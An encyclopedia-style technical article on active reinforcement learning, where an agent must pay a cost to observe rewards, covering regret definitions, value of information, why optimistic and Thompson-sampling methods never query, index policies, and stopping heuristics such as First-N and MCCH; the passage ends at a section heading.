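# Active reinforcement learning when observing the reward has a cost

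## Choosing whether to pay to see a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees an action's reward only if it pays a cost to observe it. Rewards it doesn't observe still count towards its total. At every step, the agent therefore decides which action to take and whether to observe the reward.

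*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with an imagined medical trial. Two treatments are cheap to give, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the two treatments' average evaluations is tiny, and the experimenters must decide whether to continue. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but the standard mathematics of such trials doesn't include that cost.

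### Bandits, states and regret

That standard mathematics is the multi-armed bandit. William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, he was concerned with medical trials and the cruelty of running one blindly, without adapting the treatment as evidence comes in. The name comes from old slot machines, the "one-armed bandits" that took a player's money at the pull of a lever (*Bandits roaming Hilbert space*, 2025).

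A bandit problem has $K$ actions, called arms, and a horizon of $T$ rounds. Each arm $a$ has a fixed distribution of rewards, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a mean $\mu_a$ that the agent does not know. In the protocol in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent picks an arm $a_t$ in round $t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, drawn independently from that arm's distribution. The agent sees every reward it receives. The goal is to maximize total reward over the $T$ rounds.

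Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not always playing the best arm. Let $\mu^*$ be the mean reward of the best arm and $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ the gap of arm $a$, which is the average loss from playing it once. Ordinary regret is the sum of these losses over all rounds. If treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B 50%, the gap of B is 0.1, and giving B to 100 patients produces a regret of 10 cures. An agent that never learns keeps losing at the same rate, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. An agent that learns loses less and less per round, but to learn it must sometimes play arms that look worse. In the ordinary bandit, the reward lost this way is all the agent gives up to get information.

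In a bandit, the arms offer the same prospects in every round. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds states that can change from step to step, so a bandit is an MDP with a single state. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function $R$. In chess, the position would be the state and a legal move the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and regret in an MDP compares the agent's policies with the best one. Many such problems come in episodes. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each episode starts from some initial state and the agent then follows a policy for a fixed number of steps.

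### Adding a price for looking

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) adds to these models a query cost $c > 0$, measured in the same units as reward. Schulze and Evans write the resulting problem as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, T, c)$. The agent initially knows everything in the tuple except $P$ and $R$.

1. In state $s_t$ the agent chooses a pair $(i_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is an action and the indicator $i_t \in \{0,1\}$ records whether it queries.
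2. The action produces a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. The agent sees the new state in either case, so it can learn how its actions move it around without paying anything.
3. If $i_t = 1$, the agent sees $r_t$ and its score rises by $r_t - c$. If $i_t = 0$, it sees no reward and its score rises by $r_t$.

The total over the horizon, the return, is

$$\text{Return}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t - i_t\, c \right).$$

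Every $r_t$ is included in the sum, whatever the value of $i_t$. An agent that takes a harmful action without observing the reward still loses the points, but it doesn't learn from the loss.

For bandits, Krueger and colleagues define regret so that it includes the money spent on looking:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^* - r_t + c\, i_t \right)\right] = \sum_{a} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[n_a] + c\, \mathbb{E}[q],$$

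where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent plays arm $a$ and $q$ is its number of queries. The yardstick is an imaginary player who knows the best arm, plays it in every round and never looks. An agent that happened to play the best arm throughout but queried 40 times would still have a regret of $40c$.

Suppose an agent must treat 1,000 patients with the two treatments above and has no reason to prefer either. If it picks one blindly and sticks to it, it has an even chance of losing 100 cures, for an expected regret of 50. Alternatively, it could give each treatment to 100 patients, query all 200 results, and give the remaining 800 patients whichever treatment did better. It then loses 10 cures on the patients who got B during the test. There is also a risk of about 8% that B looks better by luck, which adds about 6 lost cures in expectation, and the queries add $200c$. At $c = 0.05$ the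 total is about 26, roughly half the regret of the blind choice. At $c = 0.5$ it is about 116, so the agent would do better to choose blindly. The two plans break even near $c = 0.17$.

Putting the £5,000 into this formula requires a monetary value for a cure. If a cure is worth £100,000, the cost is 0.05, and if it is worth £10,000, the cost is 0.5. The definition assumes that this exchange rate is known, which is a strong assumption when the reward is a judgement of quality and the cost is a day of someone's work. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) avoids this assumption by reporting the lost reward and the expected number of queries separately and studying the tradeoff between them.

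When the query cost $c$ is 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit, and the agent may as well observe the reward in every round. For any $c > 0$, querying in every round costs $cT$ in total, which grows linearly with the horizon $T$, and the agent keeps paying even after it has found the best arm. When $c$ is very large, the agent should never query. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, perfect knowledge can add at most 1 per round, so when $c > T$ a single query costs more than it could gain. The agent can then only play the arm favoured by its prior beliefs.

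Most cases of interest lie between these extremes. Krueger and colleagues observe that when $c$ is much larger than the gaps between the arms' mean rewards, query costs far exceed the reward lost during testing. The task then resembles best-arm identification, where the aim is to find a good arm from few samples and the loss depends on the arm finally chosen. When $c$ is moderate, the agent has to balance query costs against the reward lost during testing. Exploration methods for ordinary bandits do not tell the agent when to observe the reward, because observing always lowers its immediate return by $c$.

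### Two simplifying assumptions

Krueger and colleagues make two assumptions explicit: rewards arrive without delay, and the agent can query only the action it is taking now.

The assumption that rewards can be observed immediately fits a setting where a person watches the agent and answers on the spot. The paper notes that keeping such a person on call is costly, and an agent that acts much faster than a human cannot get an immediate answer from one at every step. The paper suggests a query cost that varies with the situation to address the cost of being on call, and leaves delay to later work. The assumption also fits the medical example poorly. In a similar case that Merlis and colleagues describe, patients are expected to recover within a few days whatever the doctor does, and the costly observation is a follow-up examination to see how effective the treatment was.

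Restricting queries to the current action makes sense when the human can see things that the agent's state description omits, because the human must then judge the event itself. If the description were complete, the agent could ask about past or hypothetical actions. The restriction has a large effect because the agent can learn about an uncertain arm only by playing it, accepting whatever reward it yields, and incurring the query cost. Playing an apparently inferior arm without querying gains nothing. Merlis and colleagues contrast this with a bandit model in which the agent always sees the reward of the arm it plays and may buy extra observations of arms it did not play, so it can investigate a bad arm without playing it.

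The basic model also charges the same price for every arm in every round, and it treats each observed reward as a true draw from the arm's distribution, so it doesn't model an overseer's mistakes separately. A uniform price is often unrealistic. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets the cost depend on the action, partly because of cases like evaluating AI-generated text, where checking a short factual answer takes little effort but checking a long mathematical derivation or legal argument can take substantial expert effort. When all costs are zero, the paper's definition of regret reduces to the ordinary one.

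### Where the problem came from

The 2016 workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues gave the problem its present form, though neither the name nor the idea of paid observation was entirely new. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong had used the title "Active reinforcement learning" in 2008 for a method that directs learning towards the transitions to which the best policy is most sensitive. Seldin and colleagues had studied paid observations in 2014, but with rewards chosen by an adversary rather than drawn from fixed distributions. Krueger and colleagues placed their bandit version within partial monitoring, a general family of games in which the signal an action returns may not reveal its reward. The same bandit problem is now also called "bandits with costly reward observations", after the 2023 paper *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* by Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues.

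Safety researchers took an interest in the problem because people can judge tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation far more easily than they can write reward functions for them. Training on such tasks therefore depends on human judgement, which is scarce. Tucker and colleagues call the problem highly relevant to scalable oversight, which concerns how to supervise AI systems when people can check only part of what those systems do.

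### Active learning, sparse rewards and budgets

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which data points a person should label, usually to train a classifier or regression model. In active reinforcement learning, the agent similarly chooses when to observe a reward, but an accurate model is useful only if it helps the agent earn more reward. The agent should therefore pay for an observation only when the result could change what it does. Its actions also count toward its total reward from the first round, whereas a classifier is not penalized for errors it makes during training.

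Sparse rewards are a different difficulty from unobserved rewards, though the two can look similar. A standard test case for sparse rewards is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, and Krueger and colleagues use one of length 10 in their experiments. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent walking along the chain sees its reward at every step. The reward is nearly always zero, and the agent learns from each zero that the step gave no reward. In active reinforcement learning, an agent that does not query sees no reward value. Schulze and Evans represent this with a separate symbol, $\bot$, and specify that the agent leaves its beliefs unchanged on receiving it. An agent that treated $\bot$ as zero would conclude that every unobserved action was worthless. The two difficulties occur together when an agent has to pay to see the rewards along the chain.

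The most closely related setting puts a hard budget on queries instead of charging for each one. In the model of Efroni and colleagues, the agent may make at most $B(t)$ queries by round $t$, where $B(t)$ can rise over time but never fall. Queries within the budget are free, so regret counts only lost reward. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, who had all worked on that model, later criticised it as wasteful because it encourages the agent to use up the budget whether or not the answers are useful. With a large enough budget, the earlier algorithm queries in every round, even long after the best arm is clear. Their example is a restaurant recommender that asks users for ratings, where a cap on requests is sensible but each request below the cap still annoys the user.

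A price per label, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to stop requesting labels but doesn't limit how many it can request. On a hard problem, the agent may request more labels than the available experts can supply.

The two formulations are nevertheless closely related. A limit of $B$ queries on average turns into a price in one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ \text{ subject to }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t i_t\Big] \le B \quad\longrightarrow\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \left(r_t - \lambda\, i_t\right)\Big] + \lambda B.$$

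Here $\pi$ ranges over policies. Since $\lambda B$ is the same for all of them, we only need to maximise the return defined earlier, with $\lambda$ in place of $c$. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its best value as a shadow price, the rate at which the optimum would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. For an overseer, this is the extra reward that one more label would bring. The survey's toy example is to minimise $x^2$ subject to $x \ge 1$, whose solution is $x = 1$. Minimising $x^2 + \lambda(1 - x)$ without the constraint, with $\lambda = 2$, gives the same point and the same value.

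Whether a suitable price recovers the constrained optimum has to be proved for each setting. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it does for constrained reinforcement learning with a general class of policies, where the constrained and priced problems have the same frontier of best trade-offs. Both problems can still be hard to solve, and the overseer still has to find the right $\lambda$. That value depends on how much there is to learn and how many rounds remain to use what is learned, so a budget of 100 labels can imply a high price in one problem and a price near zero in another.

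A budget that holds only on average can allow a better plan than one the agent may never exceed. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses this difference for a related task, choosing which diagnostic tests to order for a patient. Suppose the useful plans cost either £5 or £15 and the budget is £10. An average limit permits tossing a coin between the two plans, but a hard cap rules out the £15 plan. Bingham bounds the value lost under the hard cap by $\lambda$ times the difference in cost between the two plans on either side of the budget, here £10. The loss is zero when some plan on the frontier costs exactly the budget. For bandits the distinction matters less. Efroni and colleagues prove a lower bound on worst-case regret that applies even to agents that respect the budget only on average, and give algorithms that match it, up to constant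 and logarithmic factors, without ever exceeding the cap.

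## What one more observation is worth

Whether the agent should pay the query cost depends on how much it can expect the observation to increase its later reward. Krueger and colleagues measure this gain with the expected value of sample information (EVSI), from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decision theory. The information is called a "sample" because one noisy reward reveals less than the arm's true mean would. The value of learning everything outright, called the value of perfect information, is an upper limit on the value of any number of observations.

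Computing EVSI requires a belief, which is a probability distribution over the unknown rewards and transitions. The agent starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it sees something new. In a bandit, let $V_{t+1}(b)$ be the highest expected return, net of later query costs, that the agent can earn after round $t$ if it enters those rounds with belief $b$. If it plays arm $a$ in round $t$ without looking, its belief stays at $b$. If it looks, its belief moves to some $b'$ that depends on the reward. The value of looking is

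$$\text{EVSI}_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(b')\right] - V_{t+1}(b).$$

An agent playing arm $a$ should query when the expected value of sample information (EVSI) exceeds the query cost $c$. EVSI excludes the reward from round $t$ because the agent receives it whether or not it queries. In the last round, EVSI is zero because no rounds remain to use the observation.

The term $V_{t+1}$ is hard to compute because it assumes that the agent makes every later decision optimally, including every later query. A simpler one-step calculation assumes that the agent never queries again after this query, so $V_{t+1}$ is the number of remaining rounds times the highest mean under the agent's belief. This approximation can be badly wrong.

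### One observation, then two

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, while a second arm is known to give 0.5 on average. The agent's prior on $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

The uniform prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(1,1), which makes updating simple. A Beta($\alpha, \beta$) belief has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the prior mean is 1/2. Each observed success adds 1 to $\alpha$, and each observed failure adds 1 to $\beta$.

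If the agent queries the unknown arm in round 1, it sees a success half the time. Its estimate then rises to 2/3, and it plays that arm for the remaining $T-1$ rounds. Otherwise the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to the known arm, which gives a reward of 1/2. On average it earns $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{7}{12}$ per later round, compared with 1/2 without the query. The observation is therefore worth $(T-1)/12$, or 8.25 with 100 rounds, and the agent gains by querying when the cost $c$ is less than this.

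If the prior is instead Beta(2,1), its mean is 2/3, and one more observation raises the mean to 3/4 or lowers it to 1/2. Even at 1/2, the unknown arm looks no worse than the known one, so the agent has no reason to switch. The one-step calculation therefore gives the observation a value of zero, however long the horizon.

A second query can change the choice, though. Suppose the agent queries once and, if it sees a failure, queries again. The first query fails with probability 1/3, which leaves the belief at Beta(2,2). A second failure then has probability 1/2 and lowers the mean to 2/5. The agent switches to the known arm and gains 1/10 per round over the $T-2$ rounds that remain. The expected gain is

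$$\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{10}\,(T-2) = \frac{T-2}{60}.$$

The agent always makes the first query and makes the second a third of the time, so the expected query cost is $4c/3$. The plan is worthwhile when $T > 80c + 2$, which at $c = 1$ means a horizon of more than 82 rounds.

The table below lists the one-step value of observing the unknown arm under each belief, before subtracting $c$ or any reward lost by playing that arm.

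| Belief | Mean | Mean after a success | Mean after a failure | One-step gain per later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Beta(2,1) | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Beta(1,2) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/20 |

An agent that starts from the uniform prior has the belief Beta(2,1) after one success and Beta(1,2) after one failure. If it relies on one-step values, it therefore stops after a single query in either case, even if further queries cost almost nothing. If the unknown arm succeeds only 30% of the time, such an agent has a 30% chance of seeing a success first and then playing a bad arm for the rest of the horizon.

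Over 1,000 rounds, the mistake loses a lot of reward. With $c = 0.05$, an agent that queries once and then commits to an arm earns about 83 more than one that chooses without querying. If it instead queries the unknown arm 20 times and then commits to whichever arm looks better, it earns about 116 more. With perfect information from the start, it would earn 125 more.

### What one-step reasoning still gets right

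Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, study the same pair of arms in a slightly different problem. Their agent takes samples at a cost, then makes one final choice. The samples are simulations, so the agent neither gains nor loses reward while taking them. They note that the one-step policy tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one observation to change the agent's choice. They also prove that whenever the one-step policy takes another sample, the optimal policy does too, because stopping now can't be optimal if taking one sample and then stopping is better.

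They also prove a partial converse. Stopping is optimal if the one-step policy would stop now and in every belief the agent could later reach. When the known arm pays $\lambda$, the one-step gain after $n$ samples is at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$, which is the 1/12 above when $\lambda = 1/2$ and $n = 0$. Once $n$ is large enough, the gain is below the cost $c$ whatever the results have been, so the optimal policy takes at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$ samples, or 22 when $c = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. An agent that reuses its choice over many rounds has more to gain from each sample, so its maximum is higher.

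Another limit comes from Hay and colleagues, who show that the optimal policy's expected number of samples can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a sample. The argument carries over to active bandits, because an agent whose expected query costs exceeded the value of perfect information would do better never to query. In the example with the uniform prior, perfect information is worth $T/8$, so with 100 rounds and $c = 0.5$ the agent should expect to make at most 25 queries.

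In a simulation with 25 arms, the one-step policy stopped improving as the sampling cost fell, since it soon reached beliefs where no single sample could change its choice. Hay and colleagues also tested a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of future samples but only from one arm at a time. It had lower regret than every other method they tested in that simulation. It also avoids the one-step policy's failure in the Beta(2,1) example, where the useful plan involves two observations of the same arm.

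### Why standard exploration methods never query

Most practical reinforcement learning algorithms explore by simpler principles instead of calculating the value of information. Schulze and Evans show that several of the most successful of these principles fail when observing the reward has a cost.

The cause is the same in each case. Consider a fixed model, in which the rewards and transitions are already settled. There the agent has nothing to learn, and looking changes neither the reward nor the next state. Let $Q(s, (i,a))$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with $i = 1$ if the agent queries and $i = 0$ if it doesn't, and acting optimally afterwards. Then

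$$Q(s, (1,a)) = Q(s, (0,a)) - c$$

for every state and action. In any fixed model, the same action without the query is better by exactly $c$.

Optimism adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and then plans as if the inflated rewards were true. This works well in an ordinary bandit, because the agent tries the uncertain arm and the reward either confirms the high estimate or lowers it. When seeing the reward requires a query that costs $c$, an optimistic agent never queries, because it plans optimally for one fixed model, where a query loses $c$ and gains nothing. Thompson sampling never queries either, because each time it draws a model at random from the agent's belief, it acts optimally for that model.

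Q-learning keeps an estimate of $Q$ for each state and action and adjusts it after each step, without planning with a model. An agent that explores at random will sometimes query by chance. Each such query costs $c$ and leads to the same next state as not querying, so the agent learns to avoid querying. Schulze and Evans conclude that such a learner fails whenever it needs to query some actions many times. Querying improves the agent's belief, but its estimates depend only on the state of the environment, not on that belief.

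These methods have the same weakness outside active reinforcement learning. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with $k$ ordinary actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of at most 1/2, but the size of that reward reveals which ordinary action is the good one. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because it can't be the best, and instead eliminates the ordinary actions one at a time. With 100 ordinary actions, it loses about 50 rewards on average before finding the right one. Taking the extra action once would lose less than one reward. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) uses the same example and shows that optimistic methods based on upper confidence bounds also do badly on it. The paper proposes information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward an action is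 expected to lose against what the action reveals about the best choice, so it can take an action already known to be inferior.

Observing the reward at a cost is always an inferior action of this kind. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts next to the small coin and can see a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which has a cost. The best long-run policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate never falls and it keeps going left.

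Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, fix the problem with optimism by alternating an optimistic learner with a second exploration process that pushes the agent to observe rewards it has not yet seen. The agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never managed to observe.

### Why no arm-by-arm score is enough

In an ordinary bandit with independent arms and rewards discounted by a constant factor each round, it is optimal to play the arm with the highest Gittins index, a score that depends only on that arm's own history. If a similar score existed for active bandits, the agent could value observations of each arm separately.

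Hay and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent pays for information and then makes one choice. Option A is worth $-1.5$ or $1.5$ with equal probability. Option B is worth $0.25$ or $1.75$ with equal probability. A third option has a known value $\lambda$, and learning the exact value of A or B costs 0.2. If $\lambda = 0$, looking at A first gains 0.05 over choosing immediately, and looking at B first gains only about 0.01. If $\lambda = 1$, looking at A first gains about 0.14 and looking at B first gains 0.20. A score that ignores the other options would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would pick the worse observation in one of them. Krueger and colleagues draw the same conclusion for active bandits.

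Economists study a related problem called Pandora's box, which Weitzman introduced in 1979. Each box contains an unknown prize, and opening it costs money. A simple index is optimal if the searcher must open a box before taking its prize. It stops being optimal when the searcher may take a box unopened, and *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains why. Suppose a box holds 1 or 0 with equal probability and costs 0.1 to open. If the best alternative is worth more than 0.8, the searcher should leave the box alone. If the alternative is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, the searcher should open the box. Below 0.2, the searcher should take it unopened, because even a prize of 0 is hardly worse than the alternative. Weitzman's index for this box is 0.8, the point above which the alternative is better. But whether to open the box or take it unopened also depends on the alternative's value. An active learner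 faces the version of the problem that allows taking unopened boxes, since it can always play an arm without observing the reward.

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard when boxes can be taken unopened, so a fast exact method would also solve many problems that have no known fast solution. Even the best order for opening two boxes can depend on what the searcher finds in a third. But the better of Weitzman's rule and taking the box with the highest mean earns at least half of the optimal payoff, and Fu and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. Their hardness result applies to boxes that one inspection reveals completely, so it doesn't by itself prove that active bandits are hard. However, the index fails for the same reason in both problems.

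An index can still be useful without the guarantee. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, use one to choose among large language model configurations, such as different models and prompts, when each test question costs money. Their index policy is optimal if the evaluator must finish testing a configuration before recommending it. But an evaluator can recommend one that is only partly tested, and the optimality result doesn't cover that case. They use the index to decide what to test next and a separate rule, which subtracts one standard deviation from each estimated score, to decide what to recommend. In their experiments, the method often found a configuration close to the best for 1–2% of the cost of testing everything.

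### The exact solution and its cost

An agent can solve a small active bandit exactly by planning with its belief as the state. If rewards are 0 or 1 and each arm's mean has a uniform prior, the belief consists of the number of successes $s_a$ and failures $f_a$ observed so far for each arm $a$. The arm's estimated mean is $m_a = (s_a+1)/(s_a+f_a+2)$.

A further simplification is available because Schur and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by making all its queries first and then committing to one arm, for reasons covered later with the regret bounds. So after $n$ queries exactly $n$ rounds have passed. Let $W(b)$ be the best expected return from the remaining $T-n$ rounds, and let $b^{+}_a$ and $b^{-}_a$ be the beliefs after one more success or failure on arm $a$. Then

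$$W(b) = \max\Big\{ (T-n)\max_a m_a,\ \ \max_a \big[\, m_a - c + m_a W(b^{+}_a) + (1-m_a)\, W(b^{-}_a) \big] \Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of making no more queries and playing the arm that currently looks best for the remaining rounds. The second is the value of querying the most useful arm and continuing optimally. Since $W$ is zero when no rounds remain, the agent can compute it by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round and filling in a table with one entry for each possible set of counts. The Beta(2,1) calculation is a small part of such a table, in which the value of the second query makes the first one worthwhile.

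For $K$ unknown arms and a horizon of $T$ rounds, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states and the computing time at order $T^{2K}$. This is polynomial in the horizon for a fixed number of arms, but they call it completely prohibitive in practice. With two arms and 100 rounds, there are about 4.6 million sets of counts. With two arms and 1,000 rounds there are about 42 billion, and with five arms and 100 rounds about 47 trillion. One unknown arm against a known one needs only about 500,000 entries for 1,000 rounds, so the blinkered policy's one-arm calculations are manageable. Larger problems need simple stopping rules or approximate planning.

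### Observations that can't change a decision

When an MDP has several states, some rewards are not worth observing even if the agent is very uncertain about them. Schulze and Evans show this with two small MDPs in which the agent knows where every action leads but not what reward it gives.

In Late Fork, the agent moves along a line of states with only one available action in each, then chooses between two actions at the end. The rewards before the fork add the same amount to every policy's return, so only the two rewards at the fork are worth querying. With four actions before the fork, an agent that queried every action five times would incur $30c$ in query costs, of which $20c$ would be wasted.

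In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each option leads down its own path. Every reward on both paths affects which option is better, so the agent should query everywhere. One-step reasoning may again lead it to query too little, because a single reward on a long path may be too small to reverse the choice, although several together could.

Krueger and colleagues measure the value of knowing an action's reward by comparing an agent that knows it with one that has only the current belief. The value is the average difference between the two agents' returns, across environments drawn from that belief. For an unavoidable action, both agents follow the same policy and the difference is zero, assuming the action's reward gives no information about other rewards. If an unavoidable action and an optional one share some unknown feature, observing the first action's reward could help the agent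 decide whether to take the second.

In experiments, both papers found that agents could benefit from this distinction. Krueger and colleagues' value-of-information methods did better than methods that queried every state equally in a "long-Y" environment of length 10, a corridor that splits at the end. On the chain described earlier, though, the value-of-information methods queried too much and did worse overall. Schulze and Evans ran their tree-search algorithm on a Late Fork with two unavoidable actions, $c = 0.5$ and 20 episodes. It never queried the unavoidable actions, but it queried at the fork with positive probability.

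Since the agent always sees the next state, it can sometimes find out which actions are unavoidable before it queries any rewards. Suppose the agent knows that transitions are deterministic but doesn't know where the two actions at a fork lead. It can try each action once without querying the reward. If both lead to the same state, any action it has to take from there is unavoidable, so the agent can avoid the query cost for that action.

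This exploration incurs no query cost $c$, though it still uses up rounds and may sacrifice reward. It gives the agent a reason to delay its queries that doesn't exist in a bandit, where waiting only leaves less time to use the answers. Krueger and colleagues point out that in some MDPs the optimal agent learns the transitions before it observes any rewards, because knowing where actions lead lets it work out which rewards are worth querying.

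## Simple rules for when to query

Exact planning over beliefs is impractical for all but small problems, so the first papers on active reinforcement learning used simpler rules. In each paper, an ordinary learning method picks the actions, and a separate rule decides whether to query the reward. For MDPs, Krueger and colleagues picked actions with a form of Thompson sampling, which never queries on its own, so every query has to come from the separate rule.

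### Querying the first N times

The simplest rule, which Schulze and Evans call First-N, has one parameter, $N$. The agent counts how often it has queried each state-action pair, meaning an action taken in a particular state, and queries whenever the count is below $N$. The plan described earlier, testing two treatments on 100 patients each, is First-N with $N = 100$.

The designer chooses $N$ from trial runs or prior knowledge of the environment, and the rule does not adjust to the results. If treatment A had cured 18 of its first 20 patients and treatment B only 4, the agent would still pay for the other 160 evaluations, which cost 80 at $c = 0.5$. It would also pay to observe the rewards of actions it has to take anyway.

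A single $N$ works badly when some rewards are much noisier than others. Schulze and Evans give the example of one reward with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 1,000. After 10 observations, the standard error of the average is about 0.3 for the first and 10 for the second. Estimating the second as precisely as the first takes 1,000 times as many queries. First-N did well in their experiments, which they attribute partly to the choice of problems. Every reward was 0 or 1, which limits the variance, and competing actions rarely had nearly equal values.

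### Stopping when a change of mind costs too much

The mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH), which Krueger and colleagues introduced for bandits, lets the agent decide when to stop querying based on its observations so far. It compares the cost of the queries needed to change the agent's preferred arm with the reward the agent expects to lose by committing now.

The inputs are the query cost, the number of rounds left, the agent's belief and a tuning constant $\alpha > 0$. Let $n_i$ be the number of rewards seen from arm $i$ and $\hat\Delta_i$ the gap between its estimated mean and that of the current best arm. The estimated number of queries needed to close the gap is

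$$\hat m = \max\left\{1, \left\lceil 2 \min_i \big((n_i + 1)\hat\Delta_i\big)^2 \right\rceil\right\},$$

where the minimum is over the arms other than the current best. The term $(n_i+1)\hat\Delta_i$ is roughly how much extra total reward arm $i$ would need to catch up. The total of $m$ noisy rewards typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so the number of queries grows with the square of the distance.

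The agent queries if and only if

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \cdot \text{(expected regret of committing now)}.$$

If the condition holds, a standard bandit algorithm picks the arm. Otherwise the agent plays the current best arm for the rest of the horizon. The expected regret on the right-hand side equals the value of perfect information over the remaining rounds.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and the agent starts with uniform beliefs about two arms. Arm A has succeeded 3 times out of 4 and arm B 2 times out of 4, so their estimated means are 2/3 and 1/2, and $\hat m = 2$. If the agent commits to A now, it expects to lose about 0.043 per round because B may be better, or about 430 in total. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*, judged $\alpha = 0.1$ the best setting in the original experiments. With that setting, the right-hand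 side is 43. At $c = 2$ the left-hand side is 4, so the agent queries again. At $c = 50$ it is 100, so the agent commits to A after eight queries.

If an agent with query cost $c = 2$ were still querying when A had 14 successes in 20 and B had 10 in 20, $\hat m$ would be 30 and the left-hand side 60. The expected regret would have fallen to about 70, so the right-hand side would be about 7 and the agent would stop. With $\alpha = 1$ it would continue, so the decision can depend heavily on this constant.

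MCCH counts the query costs of a change of mind but not the reward lost while playing the weaker arm. In the last example, 30 plays of B would lose about 5.5 in expected reward. That loss is small next to a query cost of 60, but at $c = 0.05$ the queries would cost only 1.5. The rule also compares the cost of $\hat m$ queries with the benefit of perfect information, which $\hat m$ queries would not usually provide. The constant $\alpha$ has to compensate for both.

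Krueger and colleagues tested MCCH on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, a horizon of 10,000 rounds, and query costs of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules, using the same bandit algorithm, DMED, to choose arms in each case:

- **Knowledge gradient**, which estimates the value of querying for several rounds in a row. The calculation is practical for normally distributed rewards, so they approximated the 0-or-1 rewards with normal distributions.
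- **Querying with probability $1/t$** in round $t$. Over 10,000 rounds this makes about 10 queries on average whatever they cost, for a total of about 20 at $c = 2$ and 490 at $c = 50$.
- **Stopping when DMED selects only one arm**, which also ignores the query cost.

MCCH never quite beat the best of its rivals, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. The two rules that ignored the cost sometimes did poorly. Another experiment used $c = 2$ and six arms, one with a mean of 0.7, one with 0.5 and four with 0.4. MCCH had slightly lower average regret than DMED with a stopping time fixed in advance, and its results depended less on the choice of $\alpha$ than DMED's did on the stopping time. In later bandit tests, Tucker and colleagues found that MCCH committed earlier than their own algorithms and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm.

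Schulze and Evans adapted MCCH to MDPs. With $E$ episodes left, their agent queries whenever

$$c\,\mu < E\,(Q_{\max} - \bar V_t),$$

where $\bar V_t$ is the value per episode of the best policy it knows and $Q_{\max}$ is an upper limit on what any policy could earn. The number of queries needed to change the agent's mind is hard to estimate in an MDP, so they replaced it with a constant $\mu$, which has to be tuned.

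This version can keep querying after there is nothing left to learn. Suppose the upper bound on reward is 1 per episode, but the best available policy earns 0.9 and the agent has already found it. If $Q_{\max}$ stays at 1, an agent with $c = 0.5$ and $\mu = 10$ keeps querying until 50 episodes remain, so it queries in the first 950 episodes of a 1,000-episode run. Schulze and Evans report that, without tuning, the rule queried far too much.

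### Choosing N by simulation

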